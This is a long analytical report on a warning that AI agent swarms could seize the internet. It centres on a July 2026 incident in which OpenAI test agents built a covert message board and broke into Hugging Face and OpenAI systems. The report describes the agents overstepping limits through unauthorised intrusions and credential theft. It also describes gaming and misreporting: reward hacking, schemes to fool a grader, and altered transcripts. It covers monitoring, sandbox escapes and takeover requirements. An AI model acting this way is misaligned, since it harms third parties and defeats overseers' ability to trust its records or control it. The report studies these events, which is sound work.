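Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a more specific and useful criticism than a general charge of self-promotion. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she objects that Anthropic did not compare an earlier model with existing automated security tools or say how often it raised false alarms. Anthropic had kept that model from public release because of what it could do. Khlaaf said this suited the company's "safety first" image and made it harder for outside experts to check the claims.

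Anthropic does have an interest in raising alarm, but that only affects how much weight Amodei's word deserves. If he would have published the warning whether or not the danger was real, the fact that he published it is no evidence either way. Someone who had put the chance of such a takeover at 5 per cent should then stay at 5 per cent. They have no reason to drop to 1 per cent, because a company that profits from alarm would also raise it about a real danger. They should look instead at evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic, such as METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the July attack.

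It is also unclear whether raising alarm always benefits an AI company. Trent mentions that when export controls hit Anthropic's own models, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, jibed that the fear-mongering had "finally paid off". Anthropic has also committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, whatever its rivals do. Trent does not object to that step. If the evaluators can publish what they find, people will have less need to guess at the company's motives.

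Most of Trent's essay is about policy. He objects to competitors agreeing on how fast they may improve their products, which he calls "a cartel with a chaplain". But he accepts that swarms of agents that can write attacks, persist and hide are a real security problem. Someone could accept all of Amodei's claims about botnets and still think his plan would mostly protect the largest companies.

People's employers don't reliably predict their opinions in this dispute. Madduluri and Jack Nelson, who take the danger seriously, work for companies that sell security products, as do Dhamani and Notch, who are more skeptical.

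### The view in between

Sabin concluded that everyone agrees AI is making cyberattacks faster, cheaper and more capable without changing the basic tactics that defenders know. This slightly overstates the agreement, since MalwareTech sees little evidence that AI is why attackers have been getting faster. But many of the specialists who have commented on the warning would accept something like Sabin's conclusion, and would add that an attack could do severe damage without giving anyone control of the internet.

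In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) says he is much more worried about human hackers who use AI than about AI acting by itself. He thinks the press has exaggerated what agents have done on their own. According to headlines in September, OpenAI's agents had meddled with US government websites and infiltrated an Australian one. When Schneier compared the stories with the research behind them, he found failed attempts to break in and data that was mostly public already, although the agents did get round the Australian site's controls on bots. The failures are reassuring about what those agents could do, but less so about what they were inclined to try. Schneier doesn't deny that AI systems are sophisticated attackers or that they sometimes attack without being told to. He dislikes the phrase "going rogue" because it shifts responsibility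 away from the companies that set the agents their tasks.

Anthony Aguirre described to Ortutay how an AI system might escape its developer's control, but even he thinks such a system might have no clear reason to attack a hospital. A ransomware gang or a hostile government would have a reason, and he finds it easy to imagine them using AI against critical infrastructure.

The mathematician O'Neil (2026), a critic of the AI companies, shares part of Amodei's worry in *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity*. She rejects the stories in which AI kills everyone, because they begin with agents that run the world's finances and power grids obediently and without error until they turn on people. Real agents make mistakes all the time, she says, and keep breaking into things because they found that this helped them reach their goal. Yet she believes the companies have built something "that can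 take down the internet". Her reasoning is a much better argument that agents could disrupt the internet than that they could control it. Agents that make mistakes and break in wherever it helps could knock out many services, but they would struggle to hold millions of machines against people trying to recover them.

Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is less willing to say what is likely. She told Reuters that the summer's incidents made it reasonable to consider AI models spreading by themselves, but warned against reading that as a forecast. She thinks nobody can yet put a figure on the chance, which is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". "Not zero" rules out almost nothing, but the lack of evidence for a number counts against confident dismissal as much as against alarm. Ji was talking only about models spreading.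 To hold the internet for good, a misaligned swarm would have to spread and then do several other difficult things, so this must be less likely than spreading.

### Where the sides part

| Point | For the warning | Against it | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the July incident showed | Hundreds of agents can organise an attack that nobody ordered | The test was careless, with safety classifiers off | Whether it happens again under tighter controls |
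| Replication and computing power | Zhou and Freeman: small models may soon copy themselves across cheap devices | Thickstun: the best models need data centres. Lee: a provider can cut a swarm off, or someone has to pay | A small model that completes every step reliably on ordinary devices |
| Break-ins against defence | Agents can improvise, and a few suppliers reach a great many customers | Dhamani: the internet is too varied. Defenders improve as well | Whether agents find new ways in faster than people can close them |
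| Scale and persistence | Copies on many owners' machines have no central off switch | Notch: nobody has shown the steps. A long stay gives defenders more to detect | Trials in which defenders try to remove agents from a large test network |
| Timing | Amodei: a swarm could be capable of it 6 to 12 months from September 2026 | Thickstun: unlikely anytime soon | How good small models and defences are by spring 2027 |

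## What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026

Much of the dispute over Amodei's warning is about how to interpret the week of 7 to 13 July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that the intrusion was unlike anything it had handled before, because an autonomous system of AI agents had driven it from start to finish. Hugging Face had disclosed a separate breach in May 2024, in which someone gained unauthorised access to secrets, such as keys and passwords, in its Spaces service for hosting apps. Nobody has publicly linked an AI agent to that earlier breach.

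OpenAI published a long technical report on 26 August and a shorter version, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside investigation, appeared the same day. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. The accounts mostly agree on what happened and when, but they differ on why the agents attacked and whether any of the agents managed to falsify the records of their own work.

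### The test and the models

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. Each task names a flaw in a program, and the agent has to use that flaw to get a "flag", hidden data that proves it got in. Agents were told in the instructions that they would fail if they got the flag any other way.

OpenAI wanted to find out the most the models could do, so it ran them without several of the safeguards in its commercial products. It switched off the safety classifiers and left out both the standing instructions that its products give a model and the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen.

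About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI used only for internal research and never intended to release. OpenAI says the model is similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and that its training encouraged persistence and collaboration between agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public with the normal safeguards on.

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because, although the flaw was real, an agent could not use it to reach the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of about 30% to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks, or 22%. That share is lower than the creators' estimate, so either the estimate is too high or models had sometimes got the right flag for an impossible task by a forbidden route, which OpenAI's version of the test would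 not have caught. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were more likely to join those discussions.

### The weeks before

The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but the isolation had been failing since May. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking for it on an internal service that many agents shared. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around that time an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the internet access. OpenAI was training the internal research model during this period, so the model had already had some practice at communicating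 with other agents and reaching the internet.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board. On-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A week later the agents generated so much traffic that the shared service went down. OpenAI investigated, found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, and rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July.

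Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several signs of trouble and failed to act on them. The company concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It says the people in charge of the response in early July did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. They treated the outage as a security fault in one piece of software and fixed that fault.

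### From 7 to 13 July

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. On 8 July some agents with impossible tasks noticed traces of other agents in the rebuilt service and started leaving messages again.

The board that became widely used began that evening. An agent that named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, had concluded that the task could not be done and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

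Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, which led them to expect that a grader would read the record of each agent's work and fail any agent that had got its flag improperly. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag in this way. Most of what they did over the next few days was meant to get past this grader. OpenAI had never built it into its version of the test, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

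On 9 July agents took over a computing environment that a customer rented from the cloud company Modal, which gave them a base outside OpenAI. They did not compromise Modal's own platform. The next morning an agent called 38148c found login credentials for Hugging Face that users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, while METR mentions two. For the rest of that day agents tried to open accounts on Hugging Face and asked the owners of private datasets for access.

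The attack grew quickly on Saturday 11 July. Before dawn UTC, 38148c found a flaw that made a Hugging Face server give out private data, including some of the company's own credentials. Another agent reproduced the result and posted it, and hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join in. About 700 took part in all. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents it examined, all already established on the board, took part, some perhaps only briefly. In the afternoon an agent called JAN183411 got its own commands running on a Hugging Face server, and the agents spread from there. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access on several groups of machines.

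Then, at about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. The eleven agents that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early that morning. METR's investigators think that something outside the agents ended their runs, but they do not know what. The attack was therefore already fading on 13 July, when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Those agents resisted little in the examples that METR gives. One took the loss of access for a fault and decided to wait until the service recovered, and another told the board that its credential no longer worked. This is mildly reassuring about the agents' persistence, but the most active ones had already stopped, so nobody saw how they would have reacted to being locked out.

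### How one agent divided the work

About ten hours after the main board started, a new agent introduced itself there. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but much more computing allowance left. PHASEONE10841 decided to hand over its work and posted a file of its notes. Over the next two days, the new agent, whose full name METR withheld at OpenAI's request, became the most important organiser on the board.

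The coordinator assigned other agents to work on three ways of fooling the grader: replacing the program they had to attack with an easier one, falsifying the record of what an agent had done, and interfering with the grading itself. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, which often passed parts of the work on to others. METR estimates that the coordinator issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The share was nearer 20% on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, when other agents were organising the attack on Hugging Face. METR's investigators also found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs had received work traceable to the coordinator.

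Judging by these figures, the coordinator was a busy organiser but did not command the other agents. Around nine in ten assignments came from other agents, and most of the coordinator's own were about the grader. It had little to do with starting the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, it assigned some agents to look for signs that Hugging Face was hosting the programs in the test, and it seemed to lose interest when they found none.

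Some of the work required agents to risk their chances of passing. For example, an agent testing a way to replace a target program could be left with no target. The coordinator often appointed a long-running agent as a "recruiter", which looked for agents with little allowance left and persuaded them to volunteer. One recruiter pressed an agent to honour its commitment, telling it that it was already poisoned and so had no score to lose, and that its sacrifice would save hundreds of others. Several agents crashed or ended their own runs in such experiments. Others arranged to send back information about the grader after submitting their answers, when the information could no longer help them.

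The agents also developed rules for working together. They could mark something as on hold, claim ownership of it or veto a plan. In one case, a file disappeared from shared storage while the agent that owned it was not responding. A teammate with a spare copy checked how long the team had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and then went ahead. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents started signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. However, at least one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

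METR's investigators believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. But the group never found a general way past the grader during the period they studied. The investigators also could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. Agents interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to pause. The numbers are also uncertain, because METR used AI models to decide which messages counted as assignments.

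### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to steal the test solutions instead of solving the tasks. Its later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the whole intrusion this way. OpenAI's technical report gives a similar explanation. METR's investigators concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, by finding the grader's code or records of earlier runs that would show how the grader worked.

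To get a sense of the agents' reasons, METR had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
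| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or strengthening the group | 21 |

The models classified about 60 of these agents as mainly trying to understand the grader, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or records of other runs. The investigators did not have time to check these results in detail. They also note that the two motives are hard to separate, because a record of another run might contain both a solution and clues about the scoring.

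METR's interpretation fits the circumstances better. The agents already knew how to produce their flags, and many were sure that their task had no legitimate solution, so they had little to steal. OpenAI partly agrees, writing in its shorter account that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag, because of what they believed about the grader. Many agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help. JAN183411, for example, reasoned that even the records of failed attempts might contain something new, and that it had a large allowance and could help the others.

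The agents generally understood that they were not supposed to be doing this. One acknowledged in its reasoning that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. When another suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, 38148c vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), although it had itself found the credentials and the first flaw. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

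### What they reached, and who noticed

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran commands on 41 of the processes that handle datasets on Hugging Face's live systems and gained full control of at least one of the machines running them. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging system. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code with a description that made it look harmless, but nobody accepted it and it never reached the live service.

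The effect on customers was small by comparison. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, whose names suggested they held challenges and solutions from ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym. They also read some technical records of search queries. Agents copied some private data into public areas of Hugging Face, in at least one case after encrypting it. The company found no sign that the agents had tampered with the models, datasets and apps that its users download.

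The harm was therefore mostly the breach itself and the work of dealing with it. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials across the company. It brought in outside forensic specialists and advised users to replace their access tokens. It reported the incident to the police before it knew who was responsible. In early August, Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He added that if the model had been Chinese, the attack would have caused an international crisis.

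Hugging Face noticed the intrusion from a combination of security signals, which its monitoring system sorts through using a language model. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its response that weekend was too slow. When staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked them because the logs were full of real attack commands. They instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and used it to reconstruct about 17,600 separate actions by the agents over four and a half days.

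Hugging Face still did not know whose agents they were. In its disclosure of 16 July, it said that the model behind the attack might be a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight one with no restrictions. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

After 13 July, OpenAI's agents concentrated on the company's own research systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a group of machines there. The same day, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access to the service that had hosted the message board. An alert about this kind of activity finally led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them.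 Hugging Face had already replaced some of them after the attack, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI could then use provider shut-off. It began stopping the ExploitGym runs as soon as it had looked into the alert. By 23 July it had shut down all known work on that family of internal models, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. The shut-off worked, but it came more than a week after the attack on Hugging Face began, because OpenAI had not known there was anything to shut off.

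Hugging Face released its full technical timeline by the end of July. Forlini (2026) compared the two companies' disclosures in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI's full report followed four weeks later.

### The altered records

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behavior comes from transcripts, the records of what each agent reasoned, did and got back from its tools. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR evaluated, or about 7%, an agent had altered the record so that it did not match what had happened. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for more ambitious cases and found none, but could not rule them out because a good forgery would be hard to spot. At least a fifth of the agents had expressed a clear interest in changing their transcripts.

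OpenAI, by contrast, acknowledges that agents tried to falsify their records but states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Yet METR found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI may have had a different set of logs in mind, but its report doesn't explain the difference, and METR could not address it because it had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. METR's finding deserves more weight here because it is more specific and describes an example. Both accounts agree that the agents aimed their deception at the grader and hardly at all at people, which Cotra found reassuring.

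### The limits of the investigation

Three people spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data. By the third visit, they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

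OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read was from 7 July or later. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate. These limits excluded the agents' activity in May, the break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators also could not run experiments on the internal model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

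OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public. It limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than 100, and the rest had to be paraphrased. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from removals disclosed in the report.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far too much for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described the disguised change to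 Hugging Face's source code without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

Critics responded that this was not an independent investigation. OpenAI set the limits, could edit the result, and will decide whether the same people get access after the next incident, which gives the investigators a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Some critics also objected to the use of GPT-5.6 Sol, arguing that the method would fail if AI models were really conspiring, which is when people would most need it to work.

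METR had already conceded part of this in its report. It wrote that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. But it stood by its conclusions, and it thought that OpenAI had been very forthcoming and that the arrangement set a strong precedent. The report supports METR's position to some extent, because it includes findings that OpenAI had little reason to want published, such as the altered transcripts. Its numbers and its account of events from 8 to 13 July are probably about right.

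The restricted scope is harder to defend. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents gained administrator control inside one of the world's leading AI companies. That is closer to the takeover Cotra and Christiano fear than anything that happened at Hugging Face. The only detailed account of those days comes from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings.

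## Whether the incident showed misaligned agents or careless testing

Some of the specialists who play down the July attack blame OpenAI more than its agents. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Ortutay that the hack was an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told her that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". He called the sandboxes' security extremely lax and said the agents communicated because they had been rewarded for it. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from the security company Recorded Future, also attributes the failure to management.

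Amodei's warning depends on a different reading, that the agents were misaligned. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends this reading. It argues that rewarding success in training gives a model goals at several levels: to succeed at its current task, to repeat whatever helped it succeed before, and to gain abilities that make it more successful in general. On this view, the attack was a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success in ways its creators did not intend. The essay left open whether the model knew it was doing wrong, because OpenAI had not yet released the evidence, some of which METR's investigators have since read.

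### What the agents knew

The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. METR had AI models read samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often described their own or other agents' behavior as unintended. The investigators saw no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the job. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another agent decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials. The samples are small, but they are evidence against the idea that a badly designed test had simply confused the agents about what they were allowed to do.

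A few agents considered alerting a human, and their reasons for not doing so are consistent with both misalignment and careless testing. Some thought that reporting was not their task, or saw no user they could tell. Others took their concerns to the message board and treated it as the authority. The test was partly at fault, because OpenAI could have given its agents an obvious way to report a problem. But METR found that even the agents that noticed they had no way to report did not look for one.

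The agents' willingness to risk their own tasks for the group is harder to blame on poor security. Many volunteers thought they had already failed and had little to lose, so Amodei's description of them as "fanatically devoted" is too strong. One agent that still had a large allowance hesitated before agreeing to end its run for an experiment, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that a recruiter pressed to keep its word had first tried to put its experiment off for two hours. The agent that invented one of these experiments removed its own version minutes before submitting its answer, because it thought the risk to its score was too great.

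The agents also cooperated in ways that self-interest does not explain. They freely shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, and METR noticed none that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. They probably did this because OpenAI had trained them to cooperate. One researcher pointed out to METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have taken requests on the board as instructions.

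### What training had rewarded

Misra's claim about training is largely right, and the best evidence for it comes from OpenAI. After the attack, the company reviewed its training records for the models involved and found that cheating had become more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that some of the cheating had earned rewards.

In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate software that it could test but not see. The agent found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and got full marks. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a website that had no setting for it. The agent searched its surroundings, gained full control of the machine and used it to change the time. The reward made similar behavior more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common during one training run.

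OpenAI trains its leading models to work together through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own channel, and training reinforced this too. Over one run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to, became much more common.

Still, OpenAI does not appear to have wanted the result. The company says it fixes the vast majority of the cheats it observes, and ExploitGym's instructions were to use only the intended flaw. The agents did "exactly what they were trained to do" in the sense that they behaved as OpenAI's rewards had trained them to, but this was not the behavior OpenAI was trying to produce. That mismatch is misalignment, so Misra has in effect described how the agents became misaligned.

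### Why both readings can be true

Whether OpenAI was negligent in failing to prevent the agents' actions is a separate question from whether the agents were misaligned, which depends on what they tended to do when nothing prevented them. OpenAI more or less accepts both readings. It calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" in its shorter account, and concedes that it could have responded earlier.

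The evidence of carelessness is strong. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May, and on 27 June its staff let a suspicious test continue. It has since introduced monitoring in which AI models check agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It made that estimate in hindsight, but it was already using similar monitoring before the breach, mainly on its internal coding agents.

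If careless testing was the main problem, better isolation and monitoring should make such attacks very rare, and companies can put both in place within months. If the agents' tendencies were the main problem, the same behavior should recur wherever a capable model has the opportunity.

After the attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise systems outside its task. Giving the model the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This supports Guerrero-Saade, because safeguards that OpenAI already had would have made a large difference. But the tendency remained, and a company that runs tens of thousands of agents can expect to see rare behavior. A hundredfold reduction in July's 700 or so attackers would leave about seven, but the real number could have been zero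 or much higher, because the agents recruited one another and a few of them made the discoveries that let the rest in.

If the incident was the result of careless testing, that is only partly reassuring about Amodei's warning. It would mean that a misaligned swarm needs someone to be careless before it can do much damage, but in July the careless party was one of the best-funded AI companies in the world, testing a model it knew was good at hacking.

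### What July showed about a takeover

The table compares the attack with the six requirements for taking over the internet. "Partly shown" means the agents did something similar, but on a much smaller scale or under easier conditions.

| Requirement | In July 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A reason to do it | Partly shown | Agents attacked without orders, but to pass a test, not to hold machines |
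| Breaking into many different systems | Partly shown | They broke into systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI and a Modal customer's environment, often helped by leaked credentials; other attempts failed |
| Computing power out of its owner's reach | Not shown | The models ran on OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI could stop them |
| Self-replication | Not shown | Neither OpenAI nor METR describes an agent copying a model's weights |
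| Coordination across captured machines | Partly shown | About 1,200 agents worked together, but mainly through one service inside OpenAI that nobody was trying to cut off |
| Survival against removal | Partly shown | Later agents reused earlier agents' work, but Hugging Face's lock-out and OpenAI's shut-off both held |

The agents did use other people's computers. They ran commands at Hugging Face and in the environment they had taken over at Modal, and they stored files in an account on a platform that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". On Hugging Face's servers, one agent also installed a small control program that collected commands and sent back the results. Strictly speaking, this was a botnet, though a tiny one inside a single company. But the models choosing the commands stayed at OpenAI, and nothing made public suggests that any of them ran anywhere else.

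The absence of self-replication is a little less certain. Only OpenAI has given a detailed account of the days after 13 July, when copying a model would have been easiest. Duprey (2026), in *Dario Amodei Warned Rogue AI Bots Could Seize the 'Entire Internet.'*, an article for an investors' website, writes that OpenAI also discovered a "self-replicating prompt injection" that behaves like a worm. A prompt injection is text that tricks a model into following someone else's instructions. Even if Duprey is right, such a worm copies a message between models already running, and their hosts can still stop them.

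No agent is known to have continued past the end of its own run, but some of the agents' work survived. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) describes the agents passing their work to two later generations, which operated undetected for weeks. A rebuild erased the agents' first message board, but agents replaced it within three days, and the new one lasted until 20 July. OpenAI's staff then disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

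The agents had 22 spare accounts, so they had made some provision for getting back in. But they depended on OpenAI to keep launching new agents, and nobody has reported any activity by the group since the company stopped. The July incident is therefore good evidence that agents can coordinate and break into systems, but almost no evidence that they could run a persistent botnet, because the group did not meet the requirements for operating without its provider.

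### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It also called the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorization. Within weeks, outsiders and then OpenAI reported earlier incidents, which made both descriptions look weaker.

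In early September, researchers revealed that agents had taken over a largely dormant German programmers' wiki and used it to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions. Franzen reports that the agents created more than 3,700 identities and wrote about 18,000 posts under them. One agent could use several identities, so there may have been fewer than 3,700 agents. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI systems, which anyone could fake, but OpenAI then acknowledged the incident, so the attribution is firm. Franzen also cites Reuters reporting that researchers have since found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents used in this way. The public evidence for these is thinner, and nobody knows how much activity there was.

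The case of RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the programming language Ruby, is more serious. On 12 May, Maciej Mensfeld of its security team reported a major attack involving hundreds of packages, and RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for a time. Four months later, the researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx linked the packages to OpenAI. Willison (2026) sets out their evidence in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Many of the packages had "oai" in the name or the author's details, and the code looked as if a language model had written it. The packages also fetched the same sort of files as the wiki agents, using similar tricks, which Willison finds the most convincing evidence.

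Many of the packages were collecting public data from British government websites, apparently for a research task. Some also tried to steal the keys that give access to RubyGems accounts, and it is unclear whether they succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, reports that researchers counted 2,000 packages and that OpenAI replied that the tasks were benign. In that reply, OpenAI did not deny that the agents were its own, so the attribution is probably right, although outsiders first made it from circumstantial evidence.

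OpenAI has admitted that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorization in June, during training and testing, and it apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). One of the sites was a Medicare data portal. Smalley and Greig, in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026), say the portal contains private information but that the agents did not reach anyone's medical records. OpenAI identifies it as a service for Medicare statistics, which fits Bruce Schneier's view that the agents mostly obtained public data. The government learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened. On 2 October OpenAI disclosed a breach at another Australian agency (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026).

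By then OpenAI was also warning governments, public authorities and universities that its agents might have behaved improperly around their websites, according to B.T.'s *OpenAI advarer myndigheder om hændelser med AI-agenter* (2026), a Danish news report. Duprey writes that OpenAI notified dozens of third parties, and cites Reuters for a count of about two dozen incidents by mid-September, with months of investigation still to come. A warning of possible misbehavior doesn't confirm a break-in, so an organization that OpenAI contacted wasn't necessarily a victim.

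Anthropic's incidents are less well documented. Amodei has acknowledged in general terms that similar but milder things happened there, and *The Hugging Face Incident* mentions an earlier one involving a misconfigured machine. The most detailed story, about a Claude agent that posted malicious code and then invented a user to defend it, comes from Paul Christiano's talk in Toronto. It happened during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, so it does not by itself show carelessness at Anthropic. METR also notes, citing an incident report by the institute, that other companies' agents have improvised message boards. The tendency is therefore not limited to OpenAI, although most of the known cases occurred there. OpenAI's training may have made its models behave worse, or people may have looked harder at OpenAI after July.

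These cases add evidence for both misaligned agents and careless testing. Agents collecting public data were not taking a hacking test, so the unusual conditions of ExploitGym cannot explain their behavior. For months, OpenAI either did not notice what its agents had done or did not tell the people affected. Willison points out that either explanation is bad. If OpenAI did not notice, that also weakens one of the main arguments against a takeover, that a provider can always shut its agents off, because a company can only stop activity it knows about.

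The agents were also only trying to get files and answers and to find places to leave messages. None of the accounts describes them trying to keep control of a website for its own sake. This supports Schneier's complaint about the headlines. The two dozen small intrusions show that agents often cross boundaries, but together they do not amount to a large intrusion.

### Whether newer models are likely to do the same

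More than one model misbehaved in July, so the tendency was probably not unique to the internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, also joined the attack. The agents that regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems on 19 July ran on a third model. OpenAI says this model was from the same family as Astra, its next model at the time, but had different later training, which shapes much of a model's behavior. In August, OpenAI wrote that all the leading language models of the time sometimes earned rewards in unintended ways.

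In response, OpenAI is adding checks that discourage unsafe behavior during training, training agents to handle messages that arrive through unverified channels, and setting thresholds at which it will step in. It also plans to test models it uses only internally, like the one behind most of the attack. These steps address causes OpenAI found in its own records, so later models may well behave better, but in August the company gave no figures on how well the new training worked. A model can also learn to behave well in situations that resemble a test and still behave worse elsewhere.

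Even if newer models still cheat, that is weak evidence that they would seize machines. Most cheating doesn't involve tampering with anyone else's computer. OpenAI found that the vast majority of cheating in training consisted of finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of a file. An agent cheats this way to finish its task, and it can usually stop once it has the answer. Taking over machines is harder, takes much longer and rarely helps with a task, so a model that cheats in most of its runs could still lack both the skill and any reason to build a botnet.

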